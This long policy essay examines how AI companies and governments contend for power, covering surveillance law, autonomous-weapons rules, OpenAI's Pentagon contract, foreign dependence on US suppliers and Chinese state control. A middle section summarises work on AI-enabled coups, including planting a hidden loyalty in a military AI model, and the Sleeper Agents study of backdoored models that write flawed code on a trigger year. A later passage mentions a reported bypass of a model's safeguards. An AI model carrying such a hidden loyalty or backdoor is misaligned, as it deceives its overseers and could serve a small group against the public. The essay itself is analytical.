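The companies had an advantage because they knew something the government needed to know. Intelligence agencies have traditionally employed many of the best codebreakers and kept their discoveries secret. Now a company can come across such a discovery while testing a product, and it has some choice about whom to tell and when. Anthropic and OpenAI say they told the government and consulted it closely about what to publish. A less cooperative company might have tried to bargain with the same knowledge, but no public evidence suggests that either company did.

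The state has also lost a fight over cryptography. In the early 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program online, would have had to register as an arms dealer. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list.

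### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more distant danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Amodei and Patel, they start from the premise that anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers and officials willing to obey.

The next step in the argument is a forecast that AI systems will become able to do these people's jobs. Whoever controls the systems would then no longer need the people's consent. On this account, a few people could get this control in three ways. Leaders could have the systems built to obey them openly, someone could secretly train a loyalty into the systems, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. The argument therefore applies to companies as well as governments.

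Davidson described three routes to power in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. A company with no army would need very different things for each route.

| Route | What happens | What a company would need |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Someone turns the existing armed forces against the government | A hidden loyalty in the AI that runs the army's weapons |
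| Self-built hard power | A private group builds its own AI-controlled force | Factories, robots and weapons, and enough time before the state intervenes |
| Autocratisation | Elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks on their power | A leader willing to work with it, since a company holds no public office |

A military coup through a hidden loyalty is the most worrying of these in the case of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, because the state would supply the weapons. The company wouldn't need access to the military's network, since the loyalty would already be in the model's weights. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that this kind of concealment is at least possible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and this behavior survived standard safety training.

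But the researchers planted that behaviour to see whether they could remove it. There is no public evidence that any company has hidden a loyalty in a product. Anyone planning to do so would also have to keep it from their colleagues, and several employees of AI companies have resigned over much smaller things. Davidson answers that AI may soon do much of the research, so fewer people would have to know. A coup would also require an army in which AI controls most of the weapons. Even then, if the army bought from several suppliers, the plotters wouldn't control all of its weapons.

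Building a private force seems much less likely, because a company would have to hide drone factories from the state they stood in, or build them too fast for the state to react. Autocratisation is the easiest to imagine, but a company that helped a president escape elections would make the president stronger, and the president might then no longer need the company.

### Noah Smith and the monopoly on force

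The economics writer Noah Smith thinks governments won't wait to find out whether AI companies are gaining power over them. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he builds on Ben Thompson's prediction and argues that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force. If a private militia can beat the army, the government can no longer make laws or protect anyone. That is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. Like Thompson, he takes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons literally, so he sees a company's demand for full control of frontier AI as a demand for its own nuclear weapons.

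He then supposes that Anthropic builds a superintelligence that obeys the company. Amodei would in effect be "the Emperor of Earth", and if several companies succeeded, their chief executives would rule as warlords. He argues that no state, democratic or not, could accept this, and that AI companies must either overthrow the nation-state or submit to it. He recommends that they submit.

Smith's conclusion follows if a company really has a weapon that can defeat the army. The company's good intentions wouldn't help much, since it could change its mind or replace its chief executive. But Smith is too quick to say there are only two choices. Anthropic's position is a third, since a company can let a regulator block its models and still refuse to build a surveillance system. Submitting to the state's monopoly on force requires a company not to use force against the state, but doesn't require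 it to do whatever the state asks.

Smith also thinks AI agents should be regulated more like weapons, though he admits that keeping them from ordinary people would sacrifice enormous productivity gains, as would controlling cars like guns. Regulation of that kind would be close to the third option he says doesn't exist, because it would leave the companies in business and the state in charge.

### The English East India Company

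One company, the English East India Company, acquired an army and governed a large part of the world. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later charters let it raise troops and make war in Asia. After its army won battles at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more territory for it to tax. By the early 1800s its army had around 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

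The East India Company's power in London depended on money. It lent to the state and paid large customs duties, and many members of Parliament owned its stock. In 1695 the House of Commons impeached the Duke of Leeds, a leading minister, for taking a bribe to help the company, though his trial never finished.

Parliament got a chance to control the East India Company when the company ran short of cash in 1772. The next year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and used the Regulating Act to begin supervising how it governed India. In 1783 the company's allies and George III helped defeat a bill that would have put commissioners in charge. But a 1784 act created a Board of Control, through which ministers could overrule the company's directors on political matters. Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly on Indian trade in 1813, stopped it from trading at all in 1833, and transferred its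 territories to the Crown in 1858, after a rebellion in India.

The East India Company was strongest where local rulers were weak and its own government had licensed it to use force. It never ruled Britain, but its money helped delay full state control for 85 years after the Regulating Act. AI companies have money but no soldiers or power to tax, so the comparison supports concern about lobbying more than about conquest. It also suggests that a bailout would be a government's best opportunity to impose conditions. The East India Company's charter had to be renewed, which gave Parliament a regular occasion to demand changes, but AI companies have no such charter. Indians gained no say in how Britain governed them when Parliament took control, so bringing a company under state control doesn't necessarily make it accountable to the people it affects.

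### What governments still control

The American government won most of its confrontations with AI companies in 2026. It excluded Anthropic from defence work, replaced Claude on its classified networks, took two of Anthropic's models off the market and made OpenAI limit a release. VandeHei reports that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", more than the public knew about, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Anthropic won its main victory before Judge Lin, whose orders matter because the rest of the state obeys the courts.

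AI companies are also physically vulnerable to governments. Their data centres can't be moved, and they need land, permits and enormous amounts of electricity, all of which governments control, often locally. NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres in 2026. The executives and most of the researchers live where police can arrest them. A company could move some work abroad, but it would then be under another state's control, and the US government restricts exports of the chips it would need.

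These advantages depend on AI being something only a large, visible organisation can build. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If nothing else changed, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only about 100 in a little over six years at the slower rate, and in less than two at the faster one. Running a model already takes far fewer chips than training it. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone, so Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips now.

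If anyone with a hundred chips could build a dangerous model, a government could lose control of AI without an AI company gaining it, because Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't stop people from building one either.

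## Whether "any lawful use" is a real limit on government

People who want the government to decide how it uses AI usually assume that the law already restrains it. Emil Michael called the surveillance statutes "robust", and if he is right, the public loses little when a supplier drops its own restrictions. That protection depends on who decides what the law permits. According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic to allow any use that the Pentagon "deemed lawful". In practice, the department's own lawyers make that judgement first, and a court may not review it for years, if at all.

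### What the government may collect about Americans

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so the government usually needs a warrant to search a home or read someone's email. It generally doesn't need one to look at what anybody can see, such as a public social media post or a property register. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans use their First Amendment rights, for instance by going to a protest, but it has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement work.

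The law is weakest on data that agencies buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a customer's location records from a phone company. But phone apps also record locations, and data brokers sell those records. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it didn't think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. Over two and a half years, it had given its staff permission five times to search Americans' phone locations. The NSA later confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic, though not the content of their messages. The agencies reason that a purchase, unlike a court order, doesn't force anyone to hand over data.

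Agencies also pick up Americans' messages while spying on foreigners. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, the NSA has collected the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. If a target in Berlin emails someone in Ohio, the NSA gets the email, and the FBI has been able to search some of this material for the Ohioan's name. A court opinion unsealed in 2023 showed that the FBI had misused such searches more than 278,000 times, including to look up people arrested at the 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder and suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Other collection abroad falls under Executive Order 12333, which a president can rewrite without Congress's approval.

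### How AI combines lawful records

A hypothetical nurse in Ohio has a weather app on her phone, and a broker sells the phone's location history under a number instead of her name. At night the phone is at one address, and county property records list the owner's name. It is at a hospital on weekdays and at an addiction clinic on Thursday evenings. One Saturday it was at a demonstration against the war in Iran, and public posts from that afternoon show whom she went with. The government could get each of these records without a warrant. Together they reveal her job, her politics, some of her friends and possibly an illness, although she may only be giving a colleague a lift to the clinic.

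An analyst might need a day to work this out. Doing it for a million people would take more than 4,000 analysts a full year, so until recently no agency could have done it to everyone. If a language model had to read 50,000 tokens about each person, a profile would cost half a cent at the price Patel assumed for his camera estimate, ten cents per million tokens. Profiling all of the roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $1.3 million, plus the price of the data. If the model got 1% of the profiles badly wrong, about 2.6 million people would have a false profile and probably wouldn't know it.

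A court might decide that compiling a profile is a search even if collecting each piece of information in it is not. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police programme that photographed the city from planes. Anyone looking down could have seen each movement, but the judges thought the whole record let police work out too much about people's lives. This ruling is the best reason to think existing law could extend to AI profiling. However, opponents of the Baltimore programme knew what to challenge because the city had announced it.

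### How "lawful" grew in secret

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. From 2006 the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted that everyone's call records were relevant, because the NSA needed all of them to find the few that mattered. Most people would have taken "relevant" to mean records about suspects and their contacts. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order from the court that made Verizon give the NSA records of its customers' calls every day. The order covered numbers, times and durations, but not what people said.

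A company that agreed in 2012 to support "all lawful uses" would therefore have agreed to help analyse nearly everybody's phone records, and it couldn't have learned this from the statute. The government didn't think it was breaking its word, because a court had accepted its legal theory. But in May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Congress had never authorised the programme.

Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215. The Act also made the government review the secret court's important opinions for release, and it let outside lawyers argue against the government in that court. The Section 215 power lapsed in 2020. In 2024 Congress tightened the rules on the FBI's searches of Section 702 material, but an amendment that would have required a warrant for those searches failed in the House on a 212-212 vote.

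These reforms make it harder to repeat what happened with the phone records. They do much less about purchased data, which the intelligence agencies handle mainly under their own policies, and they don't require agencies to publish their lawyers' opinions. President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), forbids using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This doesn't restrict surveillance that is already lawful, and the memorandum's terms give nobody a right they can enforce in court. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls such language "lip service".

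### What Directive 3000.09 requires

No American statute specifically bans autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to them as to any weapon. The main rules specific to them are in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in 2012 as deputy defence secretary (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The Department of Defense's 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, says that such weapons "will be designed" to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must pass realistic tests against enemies who adapt. A weapon that can't keep to its commander's limits on time and place must break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator.

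The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets by itself. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Michael, who argued with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, is one of the officials at the first stage because he is now under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent, according to Breaking Defense.

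A weapon doesn't need the senior reviews if an operator supervises it and it defends a base or ship against incoming equipment rather than people. The ordinary purchasing rules are enough. Michael's example of a laser shooting down drones over a base while people sleep would probably qualify. The directive also excludes cyber tools and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it probably doesn't cover a language model that only suggests targets to an officer.

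The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though officials sometimes talk as if it did. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cites the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets, which would have little point if a person had to approve each attack.

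American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase about human judgement was deliberately vague, because the right amount depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable for a ship with seconds to stop a missile. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive explains neither what level of judgement is appropriate nor who decides. It also notes that the 2023 version replaced the word "shall", which indicates a legal obligation.

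Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* shows how much can depend on such wording. A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review, but it may attack only targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Suppose a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose.

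### Who can change the directive

The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon's leaders can replace it without a vote in Congress. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version. Trump's memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to consult.

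Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own side, but less reason to reject a reliable weapon that leaves people very little time to think.

The Pentagon has also changed a related policy without telling the public. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.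 That reply can be true of current systems without contradicting the doctrine, but an "any lawful use" clause covers future lawful uses as well as current ones.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI said it had found a way to accept "all lawful purposes" while keeping its own limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes some of the contract's clauses and lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

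The weapons clause is narrower than the red line. It stops the Pentagon from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 requires only an appropriate level of human judgement, there may be few such cases. OpenAI relies more on running its models only in the cloud, because it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This makes sense for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but it is less convincing for a weapon with a good connection, which could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre.

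The original surveillance clause was also weak, because it banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and deferred to existing law. The version added on 2 March is much better. It bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI's terms are therefore stricter than the law for this use, since an official who used ChatGPT to build the nurse's profile would break the contract even if every purchase was legal.

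The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave some room for interpretation. If an analyst searched foreign intelligence files and found Americans' emails, the Pentagon could say it wasn't deliberately monitoring those Americans. The NSA would need a new agreement to use the service, but The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messages in the week after the deal raised more questions about what the company would do for the government.

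OpenAI claims that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in law or policy would not loosen it. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for Directive 3000.09, but only in a sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons depends on what "Department policy requires". That phrase has no date, and most readers would take it to mean the policy in force at the time. The surveillance clauses cite statutes from 1947 and 1978 without specifying a version, and Congress has amended those statutes many times. A part of the contract that OpenAI hasn't published may freeze the rules.

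OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". Government suppliers often can't just end a contract, so this too depends on terms that OpenAI hasn't published. In practice its best protection is technical. It runs the models itself, operates software that checks how people use them, and has security-cleared staff working alongside the government, so it has a much better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had.

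Trump's memorandum may remove that protection. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their missions depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. The wording may allow controls that the government knows about and has approved, and agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. But software that lets OpenAI block a forbidden request is hard to distinguish from software that lets it prevent use.

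Google and xAI also reportedly accepted any lawful use, but neither appears to have published clauses as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either contract forbids tracking Americans with purchased data.

### Courts, inspectors and Congress

The government replies that it doesn't police itself, because judges can stop illegal programmes, inspectors general investigate departments from inside, and Congress controls the money.

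Courts have enforced surveillance law, but they usually need a plaintiff who can prove that the government watched them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four, because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the NSA had intercepted their calls. Four months later Snowden's leak gave Verizon's customers the proof they needed to challenge the phone records programme. By then the programme had run under court orders for seven years, and the appeals court didn't find it illegal until almost two years later. The secret surveillance court doesn't need a plaintiff, and it has caught serious violations, but it depends heavily on the government to report them.

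Judges limit the government's use of weapons even less. The father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American in Yemen, sued over the government's reported plan to kill his son. In 2010 a judge dismissed the lawsuit, partly because he thought such decisions belonged to the elected branches. An American drone killed al-Awlaki the next year.

Inspectors general can see classified files, and their reports sometimes embarrass powerful people. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of air strikes from his own phone, but Hegseth kept his job. In January 2025 Trump had dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice required by law. A federal judge later held that the dismissals were illegal but didn't reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. Also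 in January 2025, Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, leaving it too small to take formal decisions.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four projects said their requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the principles come from a memo, so ignoring them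 isn't illegal, and the GAO could only recommend improvements.

Secrecy also limits what legislators can do with what they learn. Wyden knew about the phone records programme for years, but could only hint at it in public because it was classified. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Similarly, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* could therefore report only that the department was "not publicly known" to be using a frontier model in such a weapon.

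The incoming Democratic majorities have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500. Their committees can ask in closed session which weapons have passed the senior reviews and which received waivers. But if they found a weapon that left too little to human judgement, they would have no statute to enforce unless the final defence bill contains one.

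## Countries that depend on foreign AI companies

Americans who think their government is misusing AI can sue it or vote against it. People in a country with no frontier AI company also depend on decisions by their supplier's home government, which they can't vote out.

Suppose Denmark's hospitals and ministries come to rely on an American model. The company could cut off access if it decided that Denmark was breaking its usage policy. The US government could also order the company to stop serving Denmark, even if the company objected, so the company can't promise continued access. Denmark could fine the company or ban it from the Danish market, but neither would restore the hospitals' access, and a Danish version of the US Defense Production Act wouldn't reach model weights and engineers in California.

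This worry has spread beyond activists. In January 2026 President Trump demanded Greenland, a Danish territory, and threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs before backing down. British MPs raised the episode the next month when they questioned Microsoft about the UK's dependence on its software (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft began a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

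Microsoft made this decision itself, and nothing in Smith's account suggests that the US government asked it to act. Its standard terms ban mass surveillance of civilians, a restriction similar to one of Anthropic's two red lines. Smith wrote that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that every company decides what to offer its customers.

Microsoft hosted the data but had promised not to read it, so it investigated using its own financial records, emails and internal documents. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information the company couldn't access. Even a supplier that runs the service may therefore learn only from journalists that a customer is breaking the rules.

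The unit, known as Unit 8200, probably lost little. The Guardian reported, in extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, about six weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. A second American supplier could protect Israel from Microsoft's objections, but not from a US government order to both companies.

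### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and similar offences. On 6 February 2025 Trump ordered sanctions over the court's attempts to prosecute Americans and citizens of allies such as Israel, and the US Treasury put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on the sanctions list. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

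Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection", and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further, telling British MPs in February 2026 that the ICC had decided to cut Khan off. Martin Wrigley, one of the MPs, objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions. Milward answered "We did", then repeated that the ICC controls its own users' accounts. The court has said little, so it is unclear who closed the account.

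But the US government had left American suppliers little choice. A supplier that serves a sanctioned person risks a fine of $1 million, and its staff risk 20 years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article in Justice Info. Trump's sanctions order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president forbid American companies to serve particular foreigners.

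Companies may, out of fear, do more than sanctions require. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, said her Dutch and Canadian credit cards stopped working after the US sanctioned her, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. The Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent this kind of "overcompliance". In such cases the company itself decides to go further, but it wouldn't have without the sanctions.

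The court announced in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source alternative from a company owned by the German state. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that, to prepare for further sanctions, the court had stopped using Microsoft's software by 25 September 2026. The prosecutors had also built their evidence systems with American companies, and moving evidence is much harder than replacing a word processor.

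On 9 October the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that one licence, with no end date, still lets American companies provide the court with email, office software and cloud storage, though not officials sanctioned individually. Another licence, for salaries, rent and routine services, expires on 7 April 2027. The Treasury can withdraw either licence at any time. Peter Harrell, a scholar at Georgetown University quoted by Cybernews, thinks Washington exempted software to avoid giving Europe's campaign for digital independence "more ammunition". This is plausible because the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had reportedly told diplomats in July to rebut talk of an American "kill switch".

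### Foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's June 2026 order cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's newest models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a shutdown for everyone. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities, so it cut off Americans too in order to comply.

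Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, which had prompted the order, exposed no capability that weaker models lacked. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Foreign customers got the model back with an extra filter, which Anthropic admitted would block harmless coding requests more often, and their governments had no part in agreeing to the filter.

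Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic's older models had stayed available, so most foreign users probably suffered little. The foreign partners in Project Glasswing had more to lose without Mythos 5. The government approved its return to a group of American organisations on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for partners abroad.

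Foreigners may have been lucky that Americans lost access too, because this gave American customers a reason to want the order lifted quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, suggests that companies consider controls to check AI users' nationality. If those checks become normal, a future order could cut off only foreigners.

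### What the proposed responses would protect

A country can try to protect itself from the supplier, from the supplier's government or from both.

| Response | If the company refuses | If its government orders a cutoff | What the country would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run at home | Existing copies keep working | Existing copies keep working | A guarantee of newer models |
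| Domestic computing capacity | Helps if the country has a model to run | The same, if a local company owns the computers | Frontier models, and usually chips |
| Joint purchasing | Buyers can demand better terms | Little direct protection | The home government's consent |
| Treaty | Little, unless it also covers suppliers' terms | Could require notice, or forbid a cutoff | A way to enforce the promise |

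*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding a model's weights controls the capability without depending on the supplier's policies or finances. This is right about the copy the government holds. The paper's claim that open models have reached the frontier is less convincing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated in early December that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

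That lag would matter more to a cybersecurity agency than to a health service. Both would still depend on a foreign company and its government for the next version, because the company can stop publishing its model's weights and the government can forbid their publication.

Running the models takes computing power, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 70% of Europe's cloud market. A data centre's location doesn't determine who controls the service running in it. Unit 8200's recordings were stored in the Netherlands, and Microsoft could still close the account. Milward's assurance to MPs that Microsoft's British data centres are "not on wheels" therefore doesn't guarantee that British customers would keep their service. Microsoft also offers a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time, which would give a customer some warning but wouldn't make it independent of Microsoft.

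The EU wants more capacity of its own. At a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She said the wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

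Seven centres could run open models for many hospitals and ministries. The centres will probably use mostly American-designed chips, but installed chips would keep working after an export ban, so Europe would have some years to find replacements. The centres wouldn't give Europe a frontier model unless someone also trained one there.

European ownership isn't complete protection either. In August 2026 the US, but not Italy, designated the Italian web-hosting collective Autistici/Inventati as a terrorist organisation. The collective lost its PayPal account, web domain and Italian bank account, and announced within days that it was closing. A European AI company that needed dollars or American chips could be almost as exposed. Belgium has called for EU measures to block the effect of US sanctions on the ICC. The EU already has a law that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions,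 but a bank covered by that law may have to choose between breaking it and losing access to dollars.

Joint purchasing would mainly give countries more bargaining power over the company. A supplier might accept losing Denmark's business but would be more reluctant to lose all of Europe's, so a group of states could get the notice periods and rights to old versions that the Pentagon might want from its own suppliers. But a contract with a company doesn't bind governments that can block its exports. In March 2021 Italy, with the European Commission's approval, blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, even though Australia had a contract with the company. Joint buying may still influence a home government indirectly, since Washington appears to care about its technology companies' sales in Europe.

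A treaty is the only one of these responses that would bind the home government directly. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes commitments on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these commitments would require a government to keep supplying its allies. Shared evidence about dangerous models might make cutoffs more predictable, but a promise to give notice and written reasons would help more.

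Such a promise would also have to hold even if US policy changed. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States had been suspended by February 2026, a few months after the two governments announced it. Trade treaties usually let governments restrict exports for national security reasons, and the United States would probably insist on the same exception for AI.

### What China's control over its companies costs

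A country that avoids American suppliers may end up with Chinese models, whose makers have much less freedom to refuse their own government. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many of these services must pass a security assessment. The Communist Party has committees inside most large private companies, and in 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board.

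Chinese officials can also punish a company with little fear of the courts. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest share offering in history, by his payments company, Ant Group. In the United States, Anthropic's executives also criticised the government, and a federal judge ruled that officials had broken the law by retaliating against the company.

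Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier under China's system, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. But officials can still make damaging mistakes when companies find it hard to refuse them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after the authorities encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips and the training failed.

People the state wants to watch are harmed much more. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in Xinjiang used a system that combined personal records and flagged residents for investigation, sometimes for lawful behaviour such as using a lot of electricity. A state-owned company developed the system. A private company might have built it too, but a company in China would have had little chance of refusing publicly and winning in court.

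The state's power over these companies also makes their promises less useful to foreign buyers. No Chinese supplier can credibly tell a foreign ministry that it would resist an order from Beijing. American companies have had an advantage here, and Milward used it when he told MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts. That assurance is credible only as long as American companies can oppose their government and sometimes win.
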